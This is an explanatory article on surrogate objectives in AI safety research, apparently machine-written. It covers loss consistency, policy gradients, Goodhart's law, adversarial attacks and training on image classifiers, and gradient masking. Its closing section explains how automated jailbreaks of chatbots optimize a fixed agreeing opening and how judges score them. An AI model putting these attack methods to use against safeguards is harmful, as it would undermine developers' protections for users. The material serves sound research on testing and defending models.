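# Surrogate Objectives in AI Safety Research: How They Work, Where They Diverge from Intent, and How They Are Tested

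## What a surrogate objective is and why safety goals need one

A surrogate objective is a quantity that a computer can calculate and optimize, which researchers use in place of a goal that it cannot. Machine learning has relied on surrogates for decades. For example, an engineer who wants a program to sort photographs correctly trains it on a smooth quantity that tends to fall when the number of mistakes does, rather than on the number of mistakes itself. AI safety researchers also use surrogates, but for harder goals. An intended goal is what a researcher wants to be true of a model or an attack, whether or not anyone can compute it, such as that a chatbot refuses dangerous requests or that a model no longer retains something it once learned. How well a good score on the surrogate indicates success at the intended goal depends on the surrogate and on how hard someone optimizes it.

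### Losses, gradients and the error count

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which textbooks write together as $\theta$. A loss is a number for how bad the network's output is on an example, and training is a search for parameters that make the average loss small. The gradient guides the search. It is a list of slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives how fast the loss would rise if that parameter alone went up slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step against its slope, then repeats:

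$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The lecture notes *Machine Learning* (2025) describe the stochastic version that practitioners mostly use, which at each step averages the gradients over a small subset of the training examples instead of all of them. Both versions depend on the slope of the loss, so they don't change the parameters where the loss is flat.

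The most natural loss for a classifier is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so its average is the error rate. This loss is flat almost everywhere. Grosse explains in his course notes (*Lecture 1, Part 3*) that a very small change to one parameter nearly always leaves the predicted label and the loss unchanged, so the slope is exactly zero. The exceptions are settings right on the boundary between two labels, where the loss jumps and has no slope. *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), a textbook on neural networks, points out that gradient descent on the 0-1 loss therefore never leaves its starting point.

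Cross-entropy is the usual way around this. The network outputs a probability for each class, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ that it gave to the correct class $y$ for the input $x$:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The 0-1 loss is the same whether a network gave the right answer a probability of 0.01 or 0.00001. By Grosse's figures, cross-entropy is 4.6 in the first case and 11.5 in the second, so it falls as the network improves, even while the answer is still wrong. Smoothness alone does not guarantee a useful training signal. Squared error is also smooth, but Grosse works through a confidently wrong prediction, with probability 0.0067 on the correct class, where its slope with respect to the network's raw score is only about −0.0066. The worst mistakes therefore have almost no influence on training. The slope of cross-entropy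 at the same point is −0.993, about 150 times steeper.

Cross-entropy also bounds the error rate. When a network picks the wrong label, it has given the correct class at most half the probability, so the loss on that example is at least $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If the average loss is 0.07, then at most about 10 percent of the labels can be wrong. A low error rate does not guarantee a low loss, because a network that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 makes no mistakes and still has an average loss of 0.67.

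### When the replacement is safe

That bound helps little when the data are so noisy that no classifier can get the loss near zero. A surrogate should ideally also be consistent, meaning that driving it to its optimum drives the intended goal to its optimum too. For two-class problems, *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) identifies exactly which losses are consistent.

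In their setting the label $y$ is 1 or −1, the classifier outputs a score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The surrogate is a function $\varphi$ of the product $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right. Write $R(f)$ for the error rate and $R^*$ for the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, and $R_\varphi(f)$ and $R_\varphi^*$ for the same two quantities under the surrogate. Then

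$$\psi\big(R(f) - R^*\big) \le R_\varphi(f) - R_\varphi^*$$

where $\psi$ is a function that one can compute from $\varphi$ alone. The inequality has content when $\varphi$ is "classification-calibrated", which means that at any input where one class is likelier than the other, a score of the wrong sign always costs something: the best such score still has a strictly higher expected surrogate loss than the best score overall. Bartlett and colleagues proved that the calibrated losses, and no others, are consistent for every distribution of data. For a convex (bowl-shaped) loss the test takes one line. The loss must have a well-defined slope at zero, and that slope must be negative. Two-class cross-entropy, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, has a slope of −1/2 there and passes.

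A surrogate loss can easily fail by accident. One example is a loss equal to $e^{-2a}$ for $a \le 0$ and $e^{-a}$ for $a > 0$. It falls steadily, is smooth except for a kink at zero, and looks much like the losses in common use. But at an input where the positive class has a 40 percent chance, the score that minimizes the expected loss is exactly zero. Tiny positive scores can therefore get arbitrarily close to the optimum while always predicting the less likely class.

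Calibrated losses also differ in how tightly they bound the error rate. Suppose training gets within 0.01 of the lowest possible surrogate loss. With the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - a)$, the function $\psi$ is the identity on positive numbers, so the error rate is at most one percentage point above the best achievable. With the exponential loss, $e^{-a}$, the same gap guarantees only that the error rate is within about 14 points of the best achievable.

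All of this assumes that training can choose among practically all functions and can measure the loss on the whole population. Neither is true of an actual network. In the doctoral thesis *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, Zhong (2025) considers consistency over all functions irrelevant when learning uses a restricted class of models, and instead derives bounds for particular classes, including linear models and networks with one hidden layer. Cross-entropy has such bounds too. For smooth losses, however, the bound on excess error shrinks near zero only with the square root of the excess surrogate loss, so reducing that loss a hundredfold tightens the bound only tenfold. The classical result also covers only minimizing errors on unaltered inputs. The next section discusses attackers who try to cause errors.

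### Why safety goals resist direct optimization

Sorting photographs involves one obstacle to direct optimization, the threshold between right and wrong. Safety goals tend to involve several at once, including that threshold. If a content filter blocks every message that scores above 0.5, an attacker who lowers a message's score from 0.99 to 0.51 still has it blocked, and the gradient of "blocked or not" is zero over that whole range.

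Text adds a second difficulty because it is discrete. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be shifted slightly towards another one. Suppose an attacker wants a string of 20 tokens that makes a chatbot comply with a forbidden request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ candidates and no slope to follow from one to the next. Training has the same problem, which Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) locate in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* at the step where the model draws its next token. Slopes exist up to the token probabilities, but not through the draw itself.

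Some goals are defined by human judgement. No formula determines whether a reply to a grieving user is kind, and people can label only a limited number of replies. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that perfectly translating a developer's intent into a formal objective is practically impossible. That may be too strong for narrow tasks, such as writing a program that must pass a complete set of tests, but it is hard to see what a perfect formula for kindness or harmlessness would be.

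Defences have to hold in the worst case. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, write the goal for an image classifier as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{\text{wrong label on } x + \delta\}\Big]$$

In words, the goal is to choose the parameters that give the fewest errors when an adversary may add to each image $x$ the most damaging change $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Even a thousand failed attempts do not establish that the model is robust on an image, because one successful change would refute it. The defender also has to solve the inner search, for the most damaging change, before the outer search, for the best parameters, makes sense.

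The last obstacle applies only to removing knowledge from a model. Suppose a hospital's patient records were accidentally included in a model's training data, and the hospital wants the model to be as it would have been without them. This goal is defined by comparison with a model that does not exist. A developer could build that model by retraining from scratch without the records, but developers try to remove knowledge to avoid that expense.

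### Gradients without a differentiable reward

A goal without a usable gradient does not always need a smooth substitute. Researchers can let the system act at random and use gradients to optimize its average result. Statisticians call this general method the score-function estimator, and reinforcement learning researchers call it policy gradient or REINFORCE. *Wide stochastic networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with the 0-1 loss. Small changes to a single network usually leave this loss unchanged, so its gradient is zero. A random mixture includes networks with different losses, and the average loss over the mixture does have a usable gradient.

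Let $p_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a model produces the output $x$, and $f(x)$ the reward for that output. The average reward is a sum of terms $f(x)\,p_\theta(x)$, in which only $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters. Since the gradient of $p_\theta$ equals $p_\theta$ times the gradient of its logarithm,

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

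We draw some outputs, score them with a reward $f$, and make each output more likely in proportion to its score. The reward can come from a simulator, a person or a yes/no label. According to *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, we only need to be able to evaluate $f$.

However, this method's estimates are noisy. In *CSC321 Lecture 21*, Grosse applies it to recognizing handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. This optimizes accuracy directly, with no surrogate, but he adds that nobody would actually do it this way. A wrong guess produces no update because its reward is 0, whereas cross-entropy uses the known label to adjust the scores of all ten digits at once. In longer tasks, a good outcome reinforces every action that preceded it, including the bad ones. According to the survey, if the reward is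 a sum of $D$ terms, the variance of the estimate can grow with the square of $D$.

Subtracting a constant "baseline" from the reward reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without biasing it. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is used to train current language models, does something similar. As Asadulaev and colleagues describe it, the model writes several answers to the same question, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This still fails when the outcomes that change the reward are rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, about 99 out of 100 batches of 100 attempts contain no dangerous answer, so every reward in those batches is the same and the estimated gradient is zero. Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete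 Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) is a recent attempt to handle discrete outputs using the slope of the reward itself, which usually gives less noisy estimates.

Each attempt also requires the model to generate a full answer and something to score it. In digit classification, the label shows whether the answer is correct. Harm has no such label, so a model or person has to judge each response, and judges make mistakes. Policy gradient then optimizes for the judge's labels, which are themselves a surrogate for harm. In practice, safety researchers turn to surrogates mostly because of variance, the time and compute each attempt takes, and the lack of a reliable scorer.

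### Three gaps, and Goodhart's law

Surrogates fall short in different ways, which call for different remedies. A surrogate has a specification gap when fully optimizing it can still miss the intended goal. The loss with the kink at zero has this gap, and more computing power cannot fix it because the optimum itself is wrong. A surrogate has an optimization gap when its optimum is right but the available algorithm cannot get near it. This happens with squared error on confident mistakes and with policy gradient on a one-in-10,000 event, where a better algorithm or a different surrogate for the same goal may help. A measurement gap occurs when the instrument that checks the goal is inaccurate on the very cases that optimization produces. For example, a judge might be right about 95 percent of ordinary replies but wrong about most of the strange ones that an attack algorithm finds.

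Maier and colleagues split a trained model's shortfall on its own objective into three errors: the model class is too limited (approximation), the data are finite (estimation), and the search stops early (optimization). All three are above zero in practice, so no trained model fully satisfies its objective, whether or not the objective is the right one. This is hard to dispute. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization, but nonzero errors alone don't establish this, since a small excess in a calibrated loss guarantees a small excess in the error rate. The argument has to rest on what happens under strong optimization pressure.

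Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For surrogate objectives, this means that a surrogate that closely matches the goal before optimization may no longer do so afterward.

How badly a measure fails to track its goal seems to depend on the size of the largest discrepancies between them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) treats the goal and the discrepancy as random quantities. If extreme values of both are very rare ("light tails"), statistical dependence between the two does not change the character of the effect. For a discrepancy with heavy tails, where very large errors occasionally occur, the paper constructs a case of over-optimization, in which raising the measure makes performance on the goal worse. A later section discusses over-optimization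 in trained reward models. The heavy-tailed case is a single example and does not prove that all heavy-tailed discrepancies behave this way, and nobody knows in advance which kind of tail a given safety measure has.

A common precaution is to limit how far training may move a model from where it started. The usual yardstick is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

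$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between $p$ and $q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $p$, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each outcome is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero only if the distributions are identical. The order of the distributions matters. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the divergence is 0.37 if outcomes are drawn from the biased coin and 0.51 if they are drawn from the fair one. Cross-entropy equals the divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones plus a constant that doesn't depend on the model's parameters. The GRPO objective subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the model in training and a fixed reference model. The KL budget is the amount of divergence that a developer permits.

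Training can make a rare reply much more likely even under a small limit on divergence. If it raises the probability of one dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand and keeps the relative probabilities of all other replies the same, the divergence is only about 0.006.

The table gives the usual substitution in each of the main areas of safety research that rely on surrogates.

| Area | Intended goal | Usual surrogate | What the surrogate leaves out |
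|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on classifiers | A small change to the input makes the label wrong | A high cross-entropy on the changed input | Whether the label actually changes |
| Attacks on language models | The model gives real help with a forbidden request | A high probability of an opening phrase that signals agreement | Whether the rest of the answer is harmful, or correct |
| Defences | No permitted attack succeeds | A low average loss on the attacks that a chosen algorithm finds in training | Attacks that the algorithm misses |
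| Reward modelling | Answers that people would approve of on reflection | A model's accuracy in predicting which of two answers a rater preferred | Flaws that raters overlook, and answers unlike those they compared |
| Unlearning | The model is as if it had never trained on certain data | A high loss on the data to forget and a low loss on the data to keep | Whether the knowledge is still in the parameters and can return |

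## Smooth losses for attacking and training classifiers

An adversarial example is a correctly classified input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck". The attacker may usually change each colour value by at most 8/255, about 3 percent of its range, which people barely notice. A network's robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers report accuracy under a particular attack. A weak attack misses adversarial examples and makes the network look more robust than it is.

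Adversarial training is the most common defence: the trainer shows the network altered images instead of the originals. Ideally this would solve the previous section's min-max problem, in which the attacker's search sits inside the trainer's, but the error count gives neither of them a gradient to follow. The usual version, which Madry and colleagues popularized in 2018, therefore uses cross-entropy in both places:

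$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} -\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the two searches, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*. The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point near the image and moves the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result is outside the permitted range, PGD moves it back to the nearest permitted image. After about ten steps, the trainer takes one ordinary gradient step on the parameters, using the altered images.

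### Why an upper bound suits the trainer but not the attacker

Robey and colleagues object to giving the trainer and the attacker the same loss. Cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error rate, so a trainer who reduces it to near zero also brings the error rate close to zero. But an attacker can increase cross-entropy without causing any errors, because the error rate can stay at zero while its upper bound rises. The attacker needs to maximize a quantity that is high only when the classifier has made an error.

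Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and an attacker can alter an image to produce either of two outputs. Output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. Output B gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class, so it is positive when the network is wrong. The table uses probabilities as the scores, but the margin has the same sign with the network's raw scores.

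| Output | Correct class | Best wrong class | Cross-entropy | Margin | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.01 | Right |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.02 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and fails, while one who maximizes the margin chooses B and succeeds. The problem gets worse with more classes. With $K$ classes, a loss below $\ln 2$ (0.69) guarantees a correct label and a loss above $\ln K$ guarantees a wrong one, but at a loss between the two the label can be either. That range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and from 0.69 to 6.91 for a thousand. With two classes there is no such range, and maximizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing the margin.

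The outputs in the table are hypothetical, and an attacker might never face such a choice with a real classifier. However, Robey and colleagues also construct a three-class linear classifier on which the attack that maximizes cross-entropy fails. The classifier gives a point in the plane raw scores of 1, 0 and 0, where the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the point by up to 0.8. The move with the highest cross-entropy lowers the correct score as far as possible, to give 0.2, 0 and 0. The loss is then 0.97, but the label is still right. A diagonal move gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, with a lower loss of 0.92 but a wrong label. Cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes together, whereas an error requires only one of them to exceed the correct score.

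This is a specification gap, since a better search for the maximum would not help. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, attacked a robustly trained network on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. APGD, an automatic version of PGD, left 23.9 percent of the test images correctly labelled when it maximized cross-entropy and 21.3 percent when it maximized a rescaled margin. The choice of loss changed that network's measured robustness by only 2.6 percentage points, but that is more than a tenth of its measured robustness under either loss.

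### A separate objective for the attacker

The remedy that Robey and colleagues propose is to give the two players different objectives. Let $f_j$ be the network's raw score for class $j$. The trainer still minimizes cross-entropy, but on images altered by an attacker who maximizes the margin:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta^*)\big], \qquad \delta^* \in \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; \max_{j \ne y} \; \big[f_j(x+\delta) - f_y(x+\delta)\big]$$

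This is a non-zero-sum game, because one player's gain no longer equals the other's loss. Robey and colleagues prove that the margin matches the attacker's goal exactly. If the highest margin reachable within the permitted range is positive, the change that reaches it produces an adversarial example, and if it is negative, no adversarial example exists within that range.

Their algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class. On CIFAR-10, it keeps nine altered copies of each image. At every step, it changes each copy to raise the score of its target class relative to the correct one, then brings the copy back into the permitted range. At the end, it selects the copy with the highest margin. When BETA is used in training, the trainer takes a gradient step on that copy's cross-entropy.

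The paper compares BETA with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks used by the public leaderboard RobustBench. AutoAttack includes a cross-entropy attack, an attack aimed at particular wrong classes, and a random search that uses no gradients. On nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were between 0.03 and 0.17 percentage points above AutoAttack's. For the most robust model, the estimates were 70.78 percent with BETA and 70.69 percent with AutoAttack. BETA took 30 steps from a single start, compared with AutoAttack's 100 steps and five restarts, and ran about five times faster on average.

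This is good evidence for attacks that target particular wrong classes, but weaker evidence for BETA itself, because AutoAttack's targeted component, with the same 30 steps and single start, was at least as strong on all nine models. A few years earlier, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) had presented a multi-target attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. That attack took first place on three public leaderboards and lowered the accuracy of one well-known robust CIFAR-10 model to 44.03 percent. Robey and colleagues add a proof that covers nonlinear networks, whereas the earlier analysis covered linear functions, and they use the attack in training as well as in testing.

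The proof concerns the true maximum of the margin, which gradient steps on a neural network may not find. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes one reason the search can fail. The margin's gradient is the gradient of the wrong class's score minus the gradient of the correct class's score, and one can be much larger than the other. In the paper's one-dimensional example, the correct class's gradient dominates and leads the attack to a point the model still classifies correctly. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) compared losses on a range of defended models. The margin was the most reliable single loss on average, but cross-entropy did better on some models. Attacks that switched from cross-entropy to a margin loss partway through beat the corresponding single-loss attacks. Having the right optimum therefore does not guarantee that a surrogate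 will produce the stronger attack when the search is short.

### What causes robust overfitting

Adversarially trained networks often do worse on new images if training continues for longer, which usually doesn't happen in ordinary training. Their robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the step size), then falls, while their robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. The usual precaution is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint that did best on a separate validation set.

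In CIFAR-10 experiments by Robey and colleagues, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7 percent at the best checkpoint to 39.9 percent at the end of standard adversarial training. With BETA, it fell only from 45.7 to 45.4 percent. They conclude that this drop, called robust overfitting, results from an improper surrogate and that the correct formulation is enough to remove it.

BETA's advantage is mostly at the end of training. The best checkpoints were about equally robust, with accuracy under APGD of 44.4 percent for standard training and 44.3 percent for ten-step BETA training. A developer who stops early therefore gets about the same robustness from standard training, which takes less compute. The size of the overfitting also depends on the attack used to measure it. Under APGD, the standard network lost only 1.7 points by the end of training.

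Other researchers have removed robust overfitting without changing the attacker's loss. Wang, Li and colleagues kept cross-entropy as PGD's loss and varied the learning rate. Overfitting began as soon as they reduced the rate, at whatever point in training, and did not appear by the end of the run if they never reduced it. They then combined a gentler reduction with an extra loss term that keeps the network's predictions close to those of a running average of its past parameters. Under AutoAttack, the resulting network scored 51.13 percent at its best checkpoint and 51.22 percent at its last, compared with 47.51 and 42.31 percent for standard adversarial training. In a later comparison in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), the same method scored 50.72 percent at its best checkpoint and 50.70 percent at its last.

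Their explanation is that small steps let the network memorize the altered training images. They saved adversarial examples that had fooled the network after 60 passes through the data and tested them again much later. If the learning rate had not been reduced, the network still got more than three quarters of them wrong. If it had, the network got most of them right but was less robust on new images. According to this account, the network learns to associate fragile patterns with the wrong class, which an attacker can exploit on test images.

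More data also removes the effect. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a generative model to the 50,000 real ones in CIFAR-10's training set. With no added images, accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 9.1 points between the best and last checkpoints. With 100,000 it fell by 5.4 points, and with 500,000 it did not fall. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training in which the attacker maximizes the KL divergence between the network's outputs on the original and altered images, which doesn't guarantee an error either.

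So an ill-suited attack loss is not enough to cause robust overfitting. It may still contribute, but BETA may also have succeeded because it uses more computation and is a stronger attack. Ten-step BETA takes 90 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, nine times as many as ten-step PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues found that strengthening the attack after the learning rate falls also reduces overfitting, although they did so by allowing larger changes to the image. Robey and colleagues compare BETA with PGD runs of up to 20 steps, but a cross-entropy attack given as much computation as BETA would be a fairer comparison.

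Researchers still dispute the underlying mechanism. *Soften to Defend* (2024) calls it an enigma and favours the explanation that models memorize training labels that no longer fit the altered images. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also points to memorization, particularly of the hardest training examples.

### Which losses stay consistent under attack

Robey and colleagues keep cross-entropy for the trainer because it is an upper bound on the error rate and so is safe to minimize. That is true if the loss gets close to zero, but on noisier data the trainer needs a loss that is consistent for the error rate under attack. With two classes, maximizing cross-entropy and maximizing the margin are the same attack, so BETA training and standard adversarial training solve the same problem. Any failure of consistency in the two-class case therefore affects both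 methods and can't be caused by the attacker's loss.

Such failures do occur. In the ordinary setting, a convex loss needs only a negative slope at zero to be consistent. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that the condition under attack is quite different. Write the loss as $\varphi(a)$, where $a$ is again the score times the true label, and suppose that $\varphi$ is continuous, never negative, never increases, and tends to zero for large $a$. Then $\varphi$ is consistent under attack for every distribution of data if and only if

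$$\inf_a \; \frac{\varphi(a) + \varphi(-a)}{2} \; < \; \varphi(0)$$

The left side is the lowest expected loss at an input where both classes are equally likely, and the right side is the loss there from a score of zero. The condition fails for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the hinge loss and the exponential loss, because the average of $\varphi(a)$ and $\varphi(-a)$ is never below $\varphi(0)$.

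A convex loss fails because a score of zero is optimal when an input's two labels are equally likely, and the predicted label also changes at zero. Scores slightly above or below zero give almost the same loss as zero. A classifier can therefore have a nearly optimal loss while its label flips back and forth between neighbouring points, and an attacker can change the label just by moving an input from one point to the next.

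Frank and Niles-Weed illustrate this with an example adapted from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are spread uniformly over the same ball, and the attacker can move any point to any other point in it. The best classifier gives every input the same label and is wrong half the time. If a classifier instead outputs 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else, the attacker can make every prediction wrong by moving negative examples to the centre and positive examples away from it. But the cross-entropy under attack is 0.698, barely above the optimum of 0.693. As the two outputs shrink towards zero, the loss converges to its optimum while the error rate stays at 100 percent.

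One loss that passes the test is the ramp, $\min(1, \max(0, 1 - a/\rho))$, with constant $\rho > 0$. At an evenly split input, a score of zero gives a loss of 1, while a score of $\rho$ gives an average loss of only 0.5. Every optimal score is therefore at least $\rho$ away from zero, which rules out tiny scores of alternating sign. Frank and Niles-Weed also prove that the excess error under attack is at most a constant multiple of the excess ramp loss.

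The ramp is hard to train with because it is flat wherever the classifier is wrong, so gradient descent gets no signal from misclassified examples, as with the 0-1 loss. Replacing cross-entropy with the ramp therefore removes a mismatch between the loss and the intended goal, but makes the loss harder to optimize. A shifted sigmoid, which also passes, always has some slope, but it is close to zero for confident mistakes.

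The 2023 example contradicts an earlier claim by the same two researchers. *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) stated that for absolutely continuous data, meaning data with a probability density, a loss is consistent under attack exactly when it is consistent in the ordinary sense. That would include cross-entropy. But the 2023 example uses the uniform distribution on a ball, which is absolutely continuous.

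The trouble seems to be that the 2022 argument compares the functions that minimize the surrogate with those that minimize the error. That comparison is enough in ordinary classification, but the 2023 paper points out that it is not enough under attack. There, a sequence of classifiers can approach the lowest surrogate loss without approaching the lowest error rate, as the classifiers in the ball example do.

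*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that the 2022 result holds once one adds a uniqueness condition. An adversarial Bayes classifier is one with the lowest possible error rate under attack. For absolutely continuous data, a convex loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also consistent under attack if and only if this classifier is essentially unique. This means that one can relabel any part of the region where any two optimal classifiers disagree and still have an optimal classifier. In the ball example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, but a mixture of the two can be wrong every time. The optimum is therefore not essentially unique, and convex losses are not consistent under attack.

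Whether the optimum is unique can depend on how far the attacker can move an input. If the two classes follow bell curves of equal width centred at 0 and 2, the optimum is unique when the attacker can move inputs by less than 1, half the distance between the centres. If the curves have the same centre but different widths, it is unique for attacks of any size. Frank also cites a distribution for which the optimum is not unique under any attack, however small, even though it is unique without an attacker. Nobody has a general test for uniqueness on data with more than one dimension, such as images.

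Frank has a result that is more useful in practice. If some classifier makes no errors under attack, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense is also consistent under attack. Such a classifier exists when the two classes are always more than twice the attacker's range apart. Image research arguably meets this condition by design, because the permitted changes are supposed to be too small to alter what a person sees. If a person would label every permitted version of a cat picture "cat", no picture can be within range of both a cat and a truck. Mislabelled or ambiguous images break this assumption. The theorems also cover only two classes and assume that training can choose among practically all functions. Awasthi and colleagues had shown that no loss of this worst-case kind is consistent under attack for one natural class of linear functions, as Frank and Niles-Weed noted in 2022.

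### When the attack's gradient stops being useful

Consistency concerns where a loss has its optimum, but an attack must also be able to reach it. Gradient masking occurs when following the slope of the attack's loss no longer leads to adversarial examples, although they still exist nearby. A defence that masks gradients therefore looks robust when tested with PGD, so the attack's optimization gap is also a measurement gap in the evaluation.

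*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018. Their designers claimed that all nine could withstand attackers with full access to the network, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the other partly.

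They sorted the causes into three types and built an attack for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable slope, such as a filter that cleans up the image before the network sees it. The attack runs the filter as usual, but computes the slope as if the filter left the image unchanged. This works because a good filter changes the image very little.
- Some defences alter the image or the network at random, so that the slope from any one run is misleading. The attack averages the slope over many random draws.
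- Some defences pass the image through a long chain of computations, along which the slope shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attack rewrites the search in terms of different variables, for which the chain has no effect.

Under these attacks, the six broken defences had accuracies between 0 and 9 percent, not counting any adversarial training their designers had combined with them. The seventh, tested on handwritten digits, kept 55 percent accuracy. The two defences that did not rely on masked gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, the method of Madry and colleagues, kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

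Adversarial training can still produce masked gradients on its own. Li and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, changing only the random seed. One network had an accuracy of 24.4 percent under ten-step PGD and 20.3 percent under AutoAttack, which is an ordinary gap. Another had 28.7 percent under PGD but only 10.4 percent under AutoAttack. Most of that gap came from AutoAttack's random search, which alone cut accuracy to 12.2 percent. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one with full access to the network. When it does, that is a standard symptom of masking, which a later section covers. A developer who chose between the two networks by PGD accuracy would have picked the second, which is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

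At these settings, 7 of 10 training runs showed masking. TRADES adds the KL divergence between the network's outputs on original and altered images to the ordinary loss, with a weight $\beta$. Every run showed masking with $\beta = 1$, and none did with $\beta = 6$ and at least 256 images per training step. Li and colleagues trace the masking to the KL term. The attack alters images to increase the divergence, while training adjusts the network to reduce it. Training can succeed by making the loss so jagged that the attack's gradient steps fail to increase the divergence. In some passes through the data, the masked network even labelled the "attacked" training images more accurately than the originals.

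Some runs recovered without help. For the others, Li and colleagues recommend using the slope of the loss after each attack to estimate how much further the loss could rise. A high estimate means the attack has not converged. When the estimate passes a threshold, they add random noise to the training images, which restores a smoother loss without restarting the run.

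## Objectives and judges in robustness tests of language models

Attacks on chatbots are harder to check than attacks on image classifiers, because there is no correct label to compare the answer with. Researchers who test chatbots look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with requests its developer trained it to refuse. They report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as producing the unwanted behaviour. The judge can be a person, but in large tests it is usually another language model. The result therefore depends on two surrogates, the quantity the attack optimizes and the judge that decides whether it worked.

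### The ideal objective and the fixed opening

Let $p(y \mid q)$ be the probability that a model gives the response $y$ to the prompt $q$. The model's parameters stay fixed, and the attacker can change only the prompt. For a given request, let $H$ be the set of all responses that would really help with it. The ideal objective is the probability of getting any one of them:

$$P_H(q) = \sum_{y \in H} p(y \mid q)$$

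Nobody can compute this sum, because $H$ contains an astronomical number of responses and no formula determines which ones belong to it. Most attacks that optimize a prompt automatically have instead maximized the likelihood of one fixed opening $a$, a short phrase in which the model agrees to help:

$$\min_q \; -\log p(a \mid q)$$

This loss is cheap to compute and has a usable gradient. The hope is that a model that has started to agree will carry on. Splitting the harmful responses into those that begin with $a$ and those that don't shows what the surrogate leaves out:

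$$P_H(q) = p(a \mid q)\, P(H \mid a, q) + P(H \text{ and not } a \mid q)$$

The attack raises only $p(a \mid q)$. It does nothing to make the model continue harmfully after the opening, and it does not account for harmful responses that begin differently.

In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (December 2024) used the fixed-opening objective to attack four models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) with 50 harmful requests, and labelled 800 responses by hand. A response counted as a success only if it was complete, on topic and realistic. About 90 percent of the attempts on each model failed. Llama 2 mostly refused outright, while Gemma 2 rarely refused but tended to give the agreeing opening and then an empty or useless answer.

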